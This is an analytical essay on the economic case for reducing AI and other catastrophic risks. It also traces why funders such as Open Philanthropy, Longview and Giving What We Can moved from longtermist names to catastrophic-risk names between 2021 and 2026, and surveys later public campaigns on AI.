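1. **The risk.** Ord's estimates for the next 100 years are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17%. Spread evenly over time, this is 1.85% per decade. A global catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of up to 9 billion people, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years. This is roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.
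2. **The programme.** They propose vaccines and protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect all of it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade.
3. **The effect.** They assume that the programme lowers the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, which is about a twentieth of the risk.
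4. **The lives.** With 330 million Americans, each at least 5/9 likely to die if a catastrophe happens, this saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation.
5. **The value.** At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. If the government pays everything at the start, receives the benefit only after ten years and discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The benefit exceeds the cost by more than 50%. About $517 billion of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, so the programme passes a cost-benefit test even if later generations count for nothing. These figures rest on cautious assumptions. With the main estimate of the value of a life, a 3% discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley think more likely, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

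Here too, the result depends on step 3. On the cautious figures, the programme would fail the test if it lowered the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend their figure of 0.1 percentage points by imagining a huge number of worlds that match the available evidence about ours. They think it plausible that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them, but they have no measurements to support this judgement.

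The calculation is also less informative about AI than its result suggests. The measures they priced individually total $319.6 billion, of which about $300 billion is for pandemics and at most $10 billion is for AI. They don't estimate separately how much the AI work would reduce the risk. But by their method, $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe that decade by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. Someone who accepts anything close to Ord's 10% will probably find a reduction of that size easy to believe.

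The economist Charles Jones has applied similar reasoning to AI alone. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, begins with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3% and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of GDP. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. How much a country should then spend depends on whether the money works:

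safety spending ÷ consumption = responsiveness of the risk × size of the risk × value of remaining life

Jones values a life at about 180 years of average consumption. He cautiously assumes that 1% more spending lowers the risk by only 0.01% of its level, a responsiveness of 0.01. With a 1% risk, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%. Since consumption makes up nearly all the rest of income in his model, the country should spend almost 1.8% of GDP.

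Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities, giving no weight to future generations. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. It was zero in a third of them, where the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. With his other central assumptions unchanged, assuming a risk of 0.1% instead of 1% reduces the best level to zero.

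The proportions depend on the ranges Jones chose. He treated every risk between 0 and 2% as equally likely. He told Stanford GSB (2026) that the right amount to spend was far more than anyone was spending, though he couldn't say exactly how much.

Even a little concern for the future changes Jones's results substantially. When he added a single future generation the size of the present one, the share of runs with zero spending fell from 33% to 15%.

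### More effort, or the best use of a donation?

AI risk could deserve far more effort than it gets even if AI safety is not the best use of a donation. The US government will pay at least $7 million to save an American life, while a donor can save a life abroad for about $5,000. Because the first figure is about 1,400 times the second, a project can easily be worth funding by the government's standard but not by the donor's.

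Under Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, for example, AI safety spending saves a present life for $12,500, so a donor who counts only living people should choose a good health charity instead. The US government counts only American lives, which are about one in 24 of those saved. It would therefore pay roughly $300,000 per American life, still a small fraction of what its agencies pay elsewhere.

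Lifland made this objection to an earlier version of Shulman's argument. He liked the argument but thought effective altruists should compare AI safety with the best opportunities anywhere in the world. Muehlhauser made the same distinction when he wrote that valuing future people may be necessary for AI safety to beat malaria nets, though perhaps not for it to meet a government's standard.

The case for more effort on AI safety is therefore much stronger than the claim that AI safety beats every other donation. It holds even under pessimistic assumptions about how much the money achieves, provided the risk over the next few decades is not tiny. The stronger claim about donations is true only if $1 billion reduces the risk by at least 0.0025 percentage points, or by more if the comparison includes animal charities. Informed people disagree about whether it does. In *Debating myself on whether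 extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented*, Holden Karnofsky wrote that he would focus on AI risk even with modest estimates of how many people it might affect, because the risk was so large and so neglected. He was less sure that he would do so if the risk were very small.

People can also give AI safety top priority without accepting strong longtermism. The commenter from 80,000 Hours thought it would probably be enough to value all future generations together at 10 to 100 times the present one. Even Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate of the future population implies a far higher ratio. Replying to Lifland, Alexander described his own longtermism more loosely still, as a feeling that extinction would be "extra bad", even compared with many billions of deaths.

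Self-interest supports a narrower conclusion, because someone whose work lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million lowers their own chance of dying by at most that much. Lifland thought that a person who cared only about themselves and their family would do better to enjoy life than to work on alignment. Shulman and Thornley likewise observe that few of the many people who would benefit from a safer world have a self-interested reason to work for one. The possibility that AI might kill "you and everyone you know" is a good reason to want the government to act, but it is a reason to change careers mainly for people who also care about the other 8 billion.

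### What living people could gain from AI

People alive today also stand to gain from advanced AI, so counting only them can favour speed if the risk seems low. About 60 million people, or 0.75% of the world's population, die each year. On the very optimistic assumption that advanced AI would prevent all those deaths, delaying it by a year for safety work would save present lives overall only if the delay lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. A longtermist would accept the delay for a far smaller reduction. In earlier work on the choice between growth and existential risk, Jones found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality. This gives some economic support to MacAskill's worry that people who join AI safety for their own sake might end up wanting faster development. However, someone who shares Nanda's estimate of 10–20% would still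 have strong reason to wait if waiting removed much of that risk.

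## Which organisations changed their wording, and when?

The clearest changes came in 2023, when three organisations that fund AI safety or direct donors to it replaced names about longtermism or the future with names about catastrophic risks or emerging technologies. Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy (which advises major donors) and Giving What We Can (which recommends charities and funds to the public) did so within about six months of each other. The table lists these changes and related ones from other years.

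| When | Whose name | Old name | New name | What the new name covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By mid-2021 | Open Philanthropy's work on large risks | Global catastrophic risks | Longtermism | AI, biosecurity, and recruiting people to safeguard the long-run future |
| Mid-2021 | Open Philanthropy's other work | Near-termism | Global Health and Wellbeing | Global health, scientific research, farm animal welfare and other causes |
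| After October 2021 | Legal Priorities Project | Legal Priorities Project | Institute for Law & AI | Legal research on AI only |
| May–September 2023 | Open Philanthropy's longtermist division | Longtermism | Global Catastrophic Risks | AI, biosecurity, capacity building, and research on priorities |
| May–September 2023 | A team in that division | Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism) | Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building | Finding and supporting people to work on these risks |
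| By November 2023 | A Giving What We Can cause area | Creating a better future | Reducing global catastrophic risks | Existential risks and other worldwide disasters |
| November 2023 | A Longview fund | Longtermism Fund | Emerging Challenges Fund | Risks from AI, pandemics and nuclear war |
| October 2025 | Open Philanthropy's AI programme | Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence | Navigating Transformative AI | AI safety and governance, plus work to secure AI's benefits |
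| November 2025 | Open Philanthropy as a whole | Open Philanthropy | Coefficient Giving | All its causes, with funds that other donors can join |
| 2026 | A Coefficient Giving team | AI Governance & Policy | AI Governance & International Policy | AI governance, with a separate team for US policy |

### Open Philanthropy's return to an older label

Open Philanthropy began as a project of the health-charity evaluator GiveWell. In a progress post from about early 2015, Open Philanthropy said it wanted to commit staff and money to two kinds of cause, US policy and "global catastrophic risks". It ranked biosecurity first among the risks and was also spending time on AI, geoengineering and geomagnetic storms. Its next priorities after biosecurity were dangers that posed "substantial threats of massive global disruptions to civilization in the next century". Someone with no interest in the far future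 could have accepted that list, since people alive in 2015 and their children will live through much of the century.

Even so, Open Philanthropy was already considering long-run risks. It noted that some biosecurity work would help against both natural pandemics in the near term and larger, later risks from synthetic biology. It thought work on long-run risks might be easier to sustain if it also brought visible benefits soon, but that pursuing those benefits might distract from the long-run mission.

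By mid-2021, longtermism had become the name of one of Open Philanthropy's two main divisions. In *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO*, Karnofsky announced that Alexander Berger would join him as co-CEO. Karnofsky kept the longtermist causes, which were AI, biosecurity and efforts to increase the number of people "seeking to safeguard the long-run future". Berger took the rest under the title "Global Health and Wellbeing". Open Philanthropy had been calling Berger's portfolio "near-termist" but dropped the word, partly because it wrongly implied that this work didn't value future generations.

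The two divisions also tended to judge grants differently. Karnofsky wrote that the longtermist team looked at how much a grant raised the probability of "a very long-lasting, positive future", while Berger's team looked at how much it improved health or wellbeing worldwide. So in 2021 "longtermism" referred to an aim as well as a list of causes.

Open Philanthropy put the same division on its redesigned website a year later. Gertler (2022), in *Announcing the Launch of Our New Website*, pointed readers to a new page on the difference between the "Global Health & Wellbeing" and "Longtermism" portfolios. Open Philanthropy was still using the word on 10 May 2023, when Berger (2023), in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, described how "our Longtermism portfolio" had grown.

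Open Philanthropy had renamed the team by 26 September 2023, when, according to its *Blog Posts* list, it published "New Roles on Our Global Catastrophic Risks Team". In the job descriptions, it called this the team "formerly known as the Longtermism team". The team had used the Longtermism name for about two years, while Open Philanthropy had been writing about global catastrophic risks for at least eight.

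The renamed division covered AI, biosecurity, capacity building and research on which risks to prioritise, almost the same portfolio Karnofsky had kept in 2021. Open Philanthropy wanted applicants for AI governance jobs to be broadly sympathetic to the goals and premises of several essays, including Karnofsky's "most important century" series. That series included the far-future argument, although the division's name no longer referred to it.

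The change is easiest to see in the Open Philanthropy team that recruits people to the field. In 2021 its purpose was to find more people who wanted to safeguard the long-run future. *Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building* describes the aim as increasing the number of people "who aim to prevent catastrophic events", especially events that could endanger billions. The team was formerly called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)", so its new name dropped both effective altruism and longtermism. Its description still mentions the future once, in the phrase "protecting the future of human civilization".

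Some records of individual grants also kept the older wording. In May 2024, Open Philanthropy still listed a grant to the researcher Rose Hadshar for "projects related to longtermism" under "our focus area of longtermism". Another grant, recorded in *Max Henderson career transition*, supported a move into a role "intended to improve the long-run future of humanity", but Open Philanthropy filed it under the newer label of global catastrophic risks.

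### Two new names in 2025

On 15 October 2025, Open Philanthropy renamed its AI programme from "Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence" to "Navigating Transformative AI" (*AI Program Update*, 2025). The main difference is that the new name leaves room for work on the benefits of AI, at a time when some people had mistaken Open Philanthropy for an opponent of technology. Neither name mentions future generations, so the change was not another step away from longtermism.

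Open Philanthropy stressed that the vast majority of the work it funded still aimed to prevent catastrophe. It said it was not leaving any area of grantmaking or changing how it judged grants, but it expected to broaden its AI work over time. It also wanted to support work that could improve "humanity's trajectory". That phrase is close to the longtermist idea of a trajectory change, but here it refers to the transition to transformative AI.

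A month later, on 18 November, the whole organisation became Coefficient Giving. For most of its history it had given away the money of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and it wanted a name that suited its growing work with other donors. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) gives the same mission as before, "to help others as much as we can with the resources available to us", and its discussion of the name doesn't mention longtermism. This renaming, though the most visible, therefore shouldn't be counted as a move away from the far future.

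The change altered how the work is presented to donors, with each programme becoming a fund that other donors can join. According to *Big news from Open Philanthropy Coefficient Giving today*, the capacity-building team's work now falls under two funds, Navigating Transformative AI and Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities, but the team has the same members and works on the same things.

The wider division kept the name "Global catastrophic risks". On the day of the announcement, *Open Phil's GCR team is growing* (Rosenfeld and maura, 2025) used it to recruit senior staff for the division's AI and biosecurity work. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* applies the term to anything that could severely harm people worldwide, even if the harm can be reversed, and gives the example of a pandemic that collapses the world economy. Humanity could recover from such a pandemic,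 so the term is broader than existential risk.

### Funds for the general public

Longview Philanthropy and Giving What We Can launched the Longtermism Fund in August 2022, the month MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future*. Their *Announcing the Longtermism Fund* presents it as a fund for "donors looking to support longtermist work". According to Giving What We Can's *Longtermism Fund* (2022) report, the first four grants went to groups working on AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons policy, and to the General Longtermism Team at the research organisation Rethink Priorities.

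The fund became the Emerging Challenges Fund in November 2023. Townsend (2023) wrote in *Evaluation report* that this was not "a material change to the fund's grantmaking". The main practical difference was that Longview would publish its own grant reports. Giving What We Can had previously written them but gave up this role to evaluate the fund more independently.

The fund's description changed more slowly than its name. In April 2024, Giving What We Can's page for the fund used the new name, *Emerging Challenges Fund*, but still described it as a way to support organisations "working to safeguard the long-term future of humanity". By February 2026, Giving What We Can was describing the fund's subject as "global security risks from emerging technologies".

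Descriptions of Longview itself moved in the same direction. An older version of the EA Forum's *Longview Philanthropy* entry called it "a longtermist grantmaking organization" and listed institutions for future generations among its core areas. In 2026, Giving What We Can described it as an adviser to major donors with a focus on "safely navigating emerging technologies". Both descriptions come from outside Longview, so they show how others presented it more than how it saw itself.

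Giving What We Can also renamed one of its cause areas, from "creating a better future" to "reducing global catastrophic risks". In a discussion under Barnes (2023), *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, Giving What We Can researcher Michael Townsend described the new category as a broad one that includes existential risk and is open to donors with different motives. Some want to safeguard future generations, while others think preventing a catastrophe in the next few decades is the best way to help people alive today. Giving What We Can would still include recommendations that make sense only to longtermists.

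Its recommendations matched this description. Giving What We Can set up a Risks and Resilience Fund for the renamed area and, Townsend reported, planned to split its budget equally between the Emerging Challenges Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. A donor concerned about dangers to living people could therefore end up supporting the Long-Term Future Fund.

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, had a Global Catastrophic Risks Fund by November 2023. The name used the same language as the renamed funds, but this doesn't show that Founders Pledge had ever used a longtermist name for this work.

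### From legal priorities to AI law

The Legal Priorities Project changed both its work and its name, becoming the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI). An older description in EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI* entry gives its purpose as legal research to reduce existential risk and promote "the flourishing of future generations". LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy* says the organisation now aims to promote "security, welfare, and the rule of law" as AI advances.

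LawAI says the project looked at subjects from pandemic preparedness to the design of institutions, concluded that AI was the most important legal challenge of our time, and decided to work only on that. A longtermist could have reached the same conclusion, so the new focus doesn't by itself show that the founders changed their moral views. But their public account of the organisation's origins no longer mentions existential risk or future generations. They describe the original project as a search for "the most impactful areas for legal research".

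### Who kept the word?

In November 2023, Barnes listed several of that year's renamings on the EA Forum and described a general shift over the previous six months. Barnes guessed that almost all of it came from worries about longtermism's public image, but Townsend and Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy disputed this in their own cases. Another commenter doubted there was much of a shift. They thought organisations under Effective Ventures, the legal parent of Giving What We Can, still strongly favoured longtermist projects, and pointed out that the Long-Term Future Fund was still running while a fund for global health and development had closed.

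The Long-Term Future Fund is the clearest example of a funder that kept its name through this period. In 2024, Giving What We Can still recommended it alongside the Emerging Challenges Fund and described some of its grants as outreach to get more people working "to improve the long-term future". The Long-Term Future Fund was more likely than the Emerging Challenges Fund to support early-career researchers.

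In the discussion under Barnes's post, Zabel wrote that "effective altruism" and "longtermism" were useful for their specific meanings, but that people had been applying them too broadly. She thought someone recruiting for work on AI risk should talk about AI risk, while someone discussing the moral importance of the far future should still use the word "longtermism".

The word "longtermism" became less common mainly in the names of funds, teams and cause areas. Academic philosophers have continued to use it. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad put it in the title of *Essays on Longtermism* in 2025, two years after Open Philanthropy dropped it as the name of a division. MacAskill and his colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, also still write about how to improve the long-run future.

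### Changes during 2026

In its first notable change of 2026, an administrative one, Coefficient Giving created a separate team for US AI policy. Luke Muehlhauser, who had previously run that work, renamed his team "AI Governance & International Policy". Coefficient Giving said he wanted to make the distinction between the teams clear.

A 2026 call for proposals from Coefficient Giving did more to blur the boundary between the two portfolios. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) notice gives the call's title as "Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI". Coefficient Giving wanted research and policy work to help ensure that advances in AI improve health and wellbeing, particularly for people in low- and middle-income countries. In 2021, AI had belonged to Karnofsky's longtermist division, and Berger's division had been called "Global Health and Wellbeing".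 The 2026 call put transformative AI under Berger's old heading, although its subject was much broader than preventing an AI catastrophe.

Longview decided to close the Emerging Challenges Fund, and only donations that Giving What We Can received by 30 September 2026 would count towards the final round of grants. The closing notice, Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, describes the fund's original purpose as letting any donor support work on "extreme risks from emerging technologies", whereas the 2022 announcement had invited donors who wanted to support longtermist work. Longview said that running a public fund took sustained time and attention and that it was better placed to advise major donors, so the closure is weak evidence of how well the new name worked.

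## Why did the wording change?

People close to the 2023 renamings disagree about why they happened. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 may have damaged the reputations of effective altruism and longtermism so much that funders wanted distance from both. Advanced AI may have come to seem so near that people no longer needed to appeal to the far future to explain why it mattered. Funders may have wanted to attract donors and recruits who don't share longtermist values, or may themselves have come to care less about future generations. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they lead to different expectations.

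| Explanation | When the wording should change | What else to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged reputation | After November 2022 | New names for much the same work, and less use of the name "effective altruism" too |
| Shorter timelines | After forecasts shortened, with or without FTX | The largest changes in work on AI |
| A wider coalition | Whenever the field wants more donors or recruits | Broad labels that still leave room for longtermists |
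| A change of moral view | After people changed their minds | Statements to that effect, and different reasons for making grants |

An organisation that renamed a fund to escape bad publicity would have a reason not to admit it, so its own explanation is weaker evidence than the timing of the change and its later behaviour.

### The collapse of FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, the Future Fund's main backer, ran FTX, which filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Within a year, a jury convicted him of fraud on all seven counts, and he later received a 25-year prison sentence. *The FTX Machine* (Connell, 2026) puts the amount stolen from customers at $8.8 billion.

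The Future Fund's team resigned the week of the bankruptcy. In their statement, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner, MacAskill and colleagues wrote that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business behind the fund. They thought the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its committed grants. By the end of June it had reported awarding $132 million across all its subjects, but it may not have paid all of this.

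A larger figure often appears in accounts of what AI safety lost. The New York Times' *How the Collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried’s Crypto Empire Has Disrupted A.I* (2022) reported that Bankman-Fried and his colleagues spent more than $530 million to counter what they saw as the dangers of AI. That total doesn't measure how much charitable funding disappeared, because it covers money given or promised to more than 70 organisations and includes investments in companies as well as grants.

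FTX's collapse also changed what other funders could support. In November 2022, Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist grants. It kept its existing promises, continued to make some urgent grants, and would consider FTX's former grantees if they worked in its focus areas. It had less money than before because Meta's share price had fallen.

In *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (January 2023), Karnofsky explained how Open Philanthropy ended its pause. Staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants they had made over the previous 18 months, along with some that FTX-linked funders had made. They estimated how much they could spend each year if the money had to last 20 to 50 years, and chose a cut-off that kept spending sustainable and left some room for growth. Between 40% and 70% of Open Philanthropy's longtermist spending over those 18 months would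 have met the new standard. Karnofsky still expected total longtermist funding to hold steady or grow, because so many good projects now lacked a funder. Looking back on 2023, Open Philanthropy said it had nearly doubled its annual giving in two years, to more than $750 million across all causes.

Groups that had relied on FTX had to compete for money from a funder that still called their work longtermist, so the loss of funding gave them little reason to avoid the word. If FTX changed the language, it probably did so by damaging reputations.

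### What happened to effective altruism's reputation?

The damage was greatest among people who already belonged to the movement. Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* covers 1,312 of them, surveyed in December 2022. They rated their satisfaction with the community about half a point lower, on a ten-point scale, than they remembered it being before the collapse. Because of the crisis, 58% had concerns about the movement's central organisations and 48% about its leaders, but only 25% about its principles or philosophy. Thirty-eight percent said they were less likely to associate themselves with effective altruism in public, which is the result most relevant to names.

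Supporters of longtermist causes were less worried than supporters of causes such as global poverty, even though the Future Fund had been a longtermist project. The survey may have missed people who had already left in disgust. *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*, which covers a follow-up survey by Rethink Priorities, reported that trust in Open Philanthropy and the Centre for Effective Altruism had fallen slightly further, and that 41% agreed the movement had a leadership vacuum.

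Few people outside the movement had connected FTX's collapse with effective altruism, according to surveys gathered in *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (2023). Of 233 university students who had heard of effective altruism, only 13 mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what it was or where they had heard of it. About 99% of the Americans who knew of effective altruism didn't mention FTX, and their attitudes remained positive. Opinions of effective altruism were much lower among people aware of both, by about 1.5 standard deviations, though this estimate is very uncertain.

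People's behavior changed more than public opinion did. New pledges to Giving What We Can, whose members promise to donate part of their income, were about 70% lower in 2023 than in 2022. The movement's newsletter had been gaining about 290 subscribers a month before FTX's collapse and was losing about 150 a month afterwards. Some of this decline may be due to reduced outreach funding, since FTX had paid for much of the outreach.

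The main audience for names such as "Longtermism Fund" was donors, policy staff and AI researchers, who were more likely than the general public to know about both FTX and effective altruism. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* includes reports from fundraisers that a couple of significant donors had become more cautious about paying for movement-building, while fundraising for particular causes had hardly suffered. It also relays claims that people working in policy were unusually alarmed. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that a funder had more to gain by naming a cause than by naming the movement.

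In 2025, some people were still distancing themselves from effective altruism by calling themselves "EA adjacent". During a debate about the label that April, Nanda (2025) wrote in *Neel Nanda's Quick takes* that he still identified as an effective altruist. He condemned the fraud and said it had nothing to do with whether he endorsed the philosophy.

All these surveys asked about effective altruism, and none measured the reputation of longtermism separately. David Moss, who co-wrote Rethink Priorities' first survey report, said in a November 2023 comment on Barnes's post that he knew of no research directly testing whether talk of catastrophic risks was better for public relations than talk of longtermism. He thought the answer was unclear. Any funder that changed its language to protect its image was therefore largely guessing that this would help.

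### Did the scandal cause the renaming?

The dates fit a reputational motive fairly well. Open Philanthropy, Giving What We Can and Longview all made their changes within about a year of FTX's bankruptcy. Open Philanthropy removed "effective altruism" and "longtermism" from the name of its recruitment team, and the bankruptcy had brought bad publicity to both terms. Longview renamed its fund but kept much the same approach to grants. Barnes found it disorienting that the community had gone so quickly from enthusiasm about MacAskill's book to "essentially disowning the word longtermism", with very little explanation.

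However, Open Philanthropy did not drop the word "longtermist" right away. Karnofsky used it in the title of a post two months after the bankruptcy, and Berger still used it in May 2023. This delay is evidence against a sudden retreat, but it doesn't rule out concern about image, because renaming a division takes time.

The arguments for the new language also predate the scandal. Nanda and Alexander published their arguments for talking directly about existential risk in February and April 2022, when Bankman-Fried was still a celebrated donor. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy told Barnes in a reply that she had drafted and shared a memo on the subject that summer, which she took as evidence that her own reasons were mostly not about public relations. She thought people doing outreach often cared mainly about AI or other catastrophic risks but used the language of effective altruism and longtermism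 out of habit.

Zabel's evidence is better than a bare denial because she shared the draft with people who could contradict her. It shows that FTX didn't give her the idea. But Barnes blamed concerns about longtermism's public image in general, without mentioning FTX, and people could have had such concerns in the summer of 2022. Zabel didn't publish the memo until 2023, the year Open Philanthropy renamed its division. The FTX scandal could have made both steps easier without being the original reason for either. It better explains why organisations acted in 2023 than why some of their staff preferred the new language.

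### Shorter timelines

In April 2022, Alexander put a 50% chance on transformative AI by 2052, which was 30 years away. Häggström noted that many forecasts had fallen to less than ten years by 2024. In April 2025, a commenter replying to Nanda thought that effective altruism had become mainly a movement about AGI arriving within three to ten years, and that its most conservative members expected it within 35. If the commenter was right, Alexander's 30-year estimate would have looked unusually slow to most members by then. The comparison is rough, because AGI and transformative AI are not the same thing.

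Not everyone came to expect AGI sooner. The same commenter put the chance of AGI before 2030 at well under 0.1%. He complained that effective altruists dismissed the AI researcher Yann LeCun, surveys of AI experts, and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction). He thought many more people expected a long wait than a short one. But his own confidence was extreme, and one of his examples, Apple's delay of a new version of its Siri assistant until 2027, does little to support it.

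This explanation depends on what the people choosing the names believed. Zabel told Barnes that further moves towards shorter AI timelines had substantially increased her preference for "global catastrophic risks" over "longtermism". She thought that as AI drew closer, more of the people doing outreach would mostly want to discuss AI or catastrophic risks in particular.

Living people also lose more if a catastrophe comes sooner. Someone who was 30 in 2022 and would otherwise live to 80 loses 20 years of life in a catastrophe in 2052, but 42 years in one in 2030. An earlier date leaves less time to prepare, so delay becomes harder to justify. But most people alive in 2022 could expect to live to 2052, so advocates could have made the present-generation case before forecasts shortened.

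Shorter AGI timelines only partly explain the new names. "Global Catastrophic Risks" and "Emerging Challenges" also cover pandemics and nuclear war, and shorter timelines alone are not a reason to rename that work. An organisation responding only to timelines would more naturally have put AI in its name. The Institute for Law & AI did so when it gave up its other subjects, but it cited AI's importance as the reason, rather than shorter timelines.

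Nanda's critic thought the movement's turn towards AGI had "nothing to do with FTX". He had followed effective altruism since before it had that name, when it focused entirely on global poverty, and he disliked the change. This is one person's impression, but he had no obvious interest in protecting the movement from embarrassment. His account suggests that AI would have taken up more of effective altruism's attention even if FTX had survived.

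### A wider coalition

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on technical AI safety, rejected Barnes's phrase "PR concerns". She thought it implied that everyone doing the work was a longtermist and that talk of catastrophe was only for outsiders. She was not a longtermist, and she expected more people like her to join. She added that even someone who cares only about a particular group has a reason to prevent a disaster that would kill most of it.

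Ian David Moss of the Effective Institutions Project gave a practical reason to expect such people. In rough calculations, his organisation had found that preventing global catastrophes was "tough to beat for cost-effectiveness" even counting only effects over the next ten years. The calculations left out animal welfare, and relying on them meant accepting very uncertain estimates.

This motive is easy to confuse with concern about reputation, since both involve finding words that more people will accept. But someone with Kosoy's view would think "longtermism" described the field poorly even if the word had an excellent reputation. A wish for a wider coalition can therefore explain why Nanda and Alexander wanted different language before FTX collapsed.

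This explanation also fits what Giving What We Can did. Townsend said it renamed its cause area to serve donors with different values, not for public relations. It also kept recommending the Long-Term Future Fund, which would be unlikely if it were trying to cut its ties with longtermism. But Giving What We Can was getting fewer new pledges at the time, so it had a strong interest in broadening its appeal whatever it thought about the philosophy.

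Townsend also said that Giving What We Can had found some of the arguments in the posts Barnes linked compelling. One of those posts was Zabel's memo, so an argument Zabel had drafted before FTX collapsed influenced another organisation after it. Some of the similarity between the renamings, which happened within a few months of each other, therefore came from people reading and agreeing with each other rather than from a shared reaction to the scandal.

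The wish for more supporters doesn't fully explain why organisations chose the language of catastrophe. Stephen Clare, another commenter, suggested talking about "caring for future generations", which he thought had warm associations and would connect with environmentalism and indigenous traditions. That phrase might also have attracted supporters, and it would have kept the moral idea behind longtermism. Giving What We Can instead dropped a name that mentioned the future. This choice makes more sense if, as Zabel thought, many people in the field were mainly interested in particular dangers.

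### Did funders stop believing in longtermism?

The people who changed the names show little sign of having changed their moral views. Townsend told Barnes that he found longtermism "very compelling" and was disappointed to see organisations move away from it. Zabel wanted to keep the word for discussions of longtermism itself. Neither said they had stopped believing that future generations matter. In Rethink Priorities' survey, two-thirds of respondents said FTX had not given them concerns about effective altruism's principles, although the survey closed at the start of 2023 and didn't ask about longtermism by name.

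Grants are unlikely to show such a change either. In January 2023, Karnofsky wrote that Open Philanthropy would ideally judge longtermist grants by their value for the long-run future, but that the reduction in the probability of existential catastrophe might serve as a rough substitute. Someone who cared only about living people could use almost the same measure, because an existential catastrophe would probably kill most of them. A grantmaker could therefore lose interest in the far future and still approve many of the same AI safety projects.

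The field's values could also shift without anyone changing their mind. If organisations recruit people who, like Kosoy, are not longtermists, the share of longtermists falls as the field grows. A broader label could therefore change the field's moral outlook by attracting such people, even if it was adopted for other reasons.

### Another reputation, in 2025

Open Philanthropy said it renamed its AI programme "Navigating Transformative AI" in October 2025 mainly to correct the impression that it opposed technology. It called itself "strongly pro-technology" and pointed to its spending on scientific research. Two smaller reasons were that it preferred to say what it was for and that the new name was shorter.

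The announcement is good evidence that Open Philanthropy considers its image when it chooses names, since it said so. But Open Philanthropy wanted to repair a reputation for hostility to technology and didn't mention FTX or longtermism, so the announcement is poor evidence about why it had renamed its longtermist division two years earlier.

Open Philanthropy also emphasised different things to different audiences. In a version of the announcement for LessWrong, a forum where many readers worry about AI causing extinction, it added that its estimate of the danger had not changed. It still found human extinction through loss of control "scarily plausible" and still wanted "emergency brake" mechanisms, but it disagreed with people who thought this danger outweighed every other risk and benefit. The two versions are consistent, but they give different impressions of what mattered most to the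 organisation.

The LessWrong version also said that Open Philanthropy might support work on "better futures", meaning efforts to make civilisation go well if it survives. Longtermists have particular reason to value such work, because a better future could benefit far more people than are alive now. In this respect, the new name could cover more longtermist projects than the old one.

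## What reasons do public campaigns give now?

The best-known open letters, books and essays on AI since March 2023 argue mainly from dangers that people alive today could face. They reach a much larger audience than news that a grantmaker has renamed a division. The first of them came out while Open Philanthropy still had a longtermist division, so campaigners were not following the funders' name changes. Between 2023 and 2026, the bigger changes were in which present-day interests campaigners emphasised and what evidence they could cite.

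| Text | Who signed or wrote it | Request |
|---|---|---|
| "Pause Giant AI Experiments" (March 2023) | At first about 1,100 people, including Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and Yoshua Bengio | A pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model |
| Statement on extinction risk (May 2023) | AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority |
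| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) | Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI | An international halt to the development of superintelligence |
| "Statement on Superintelligence" (October 2025) | More than 50,000 people, including scientists, religious leaders and politicians | A ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |
| "Pacing the Frontier" (July 2026) | More than 1,200 employees of AI companies | US support for tools that could slow AI development |
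| "We Must Pace the Frontier" (September 2026) | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinated limits on the speed of progress |

### Extinction as a danger to the living

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from new technologies, organised the pause letter. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* reported that the signatories described an "out-of-control race" between AI labs. They asked whether people should "automate away all the jobs" and risk losing control of civilisation, and they did not want "unelected tech leaders" to decide. They noted that society had paused other technologies "with potentially catastrophic effects on society", and FLI promised "a long AI summer" if society did so again. Jobs and democratic control were therefore part of the public case from the start.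 Some signatories ran AI companies, including Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture (Fortune, 2023).

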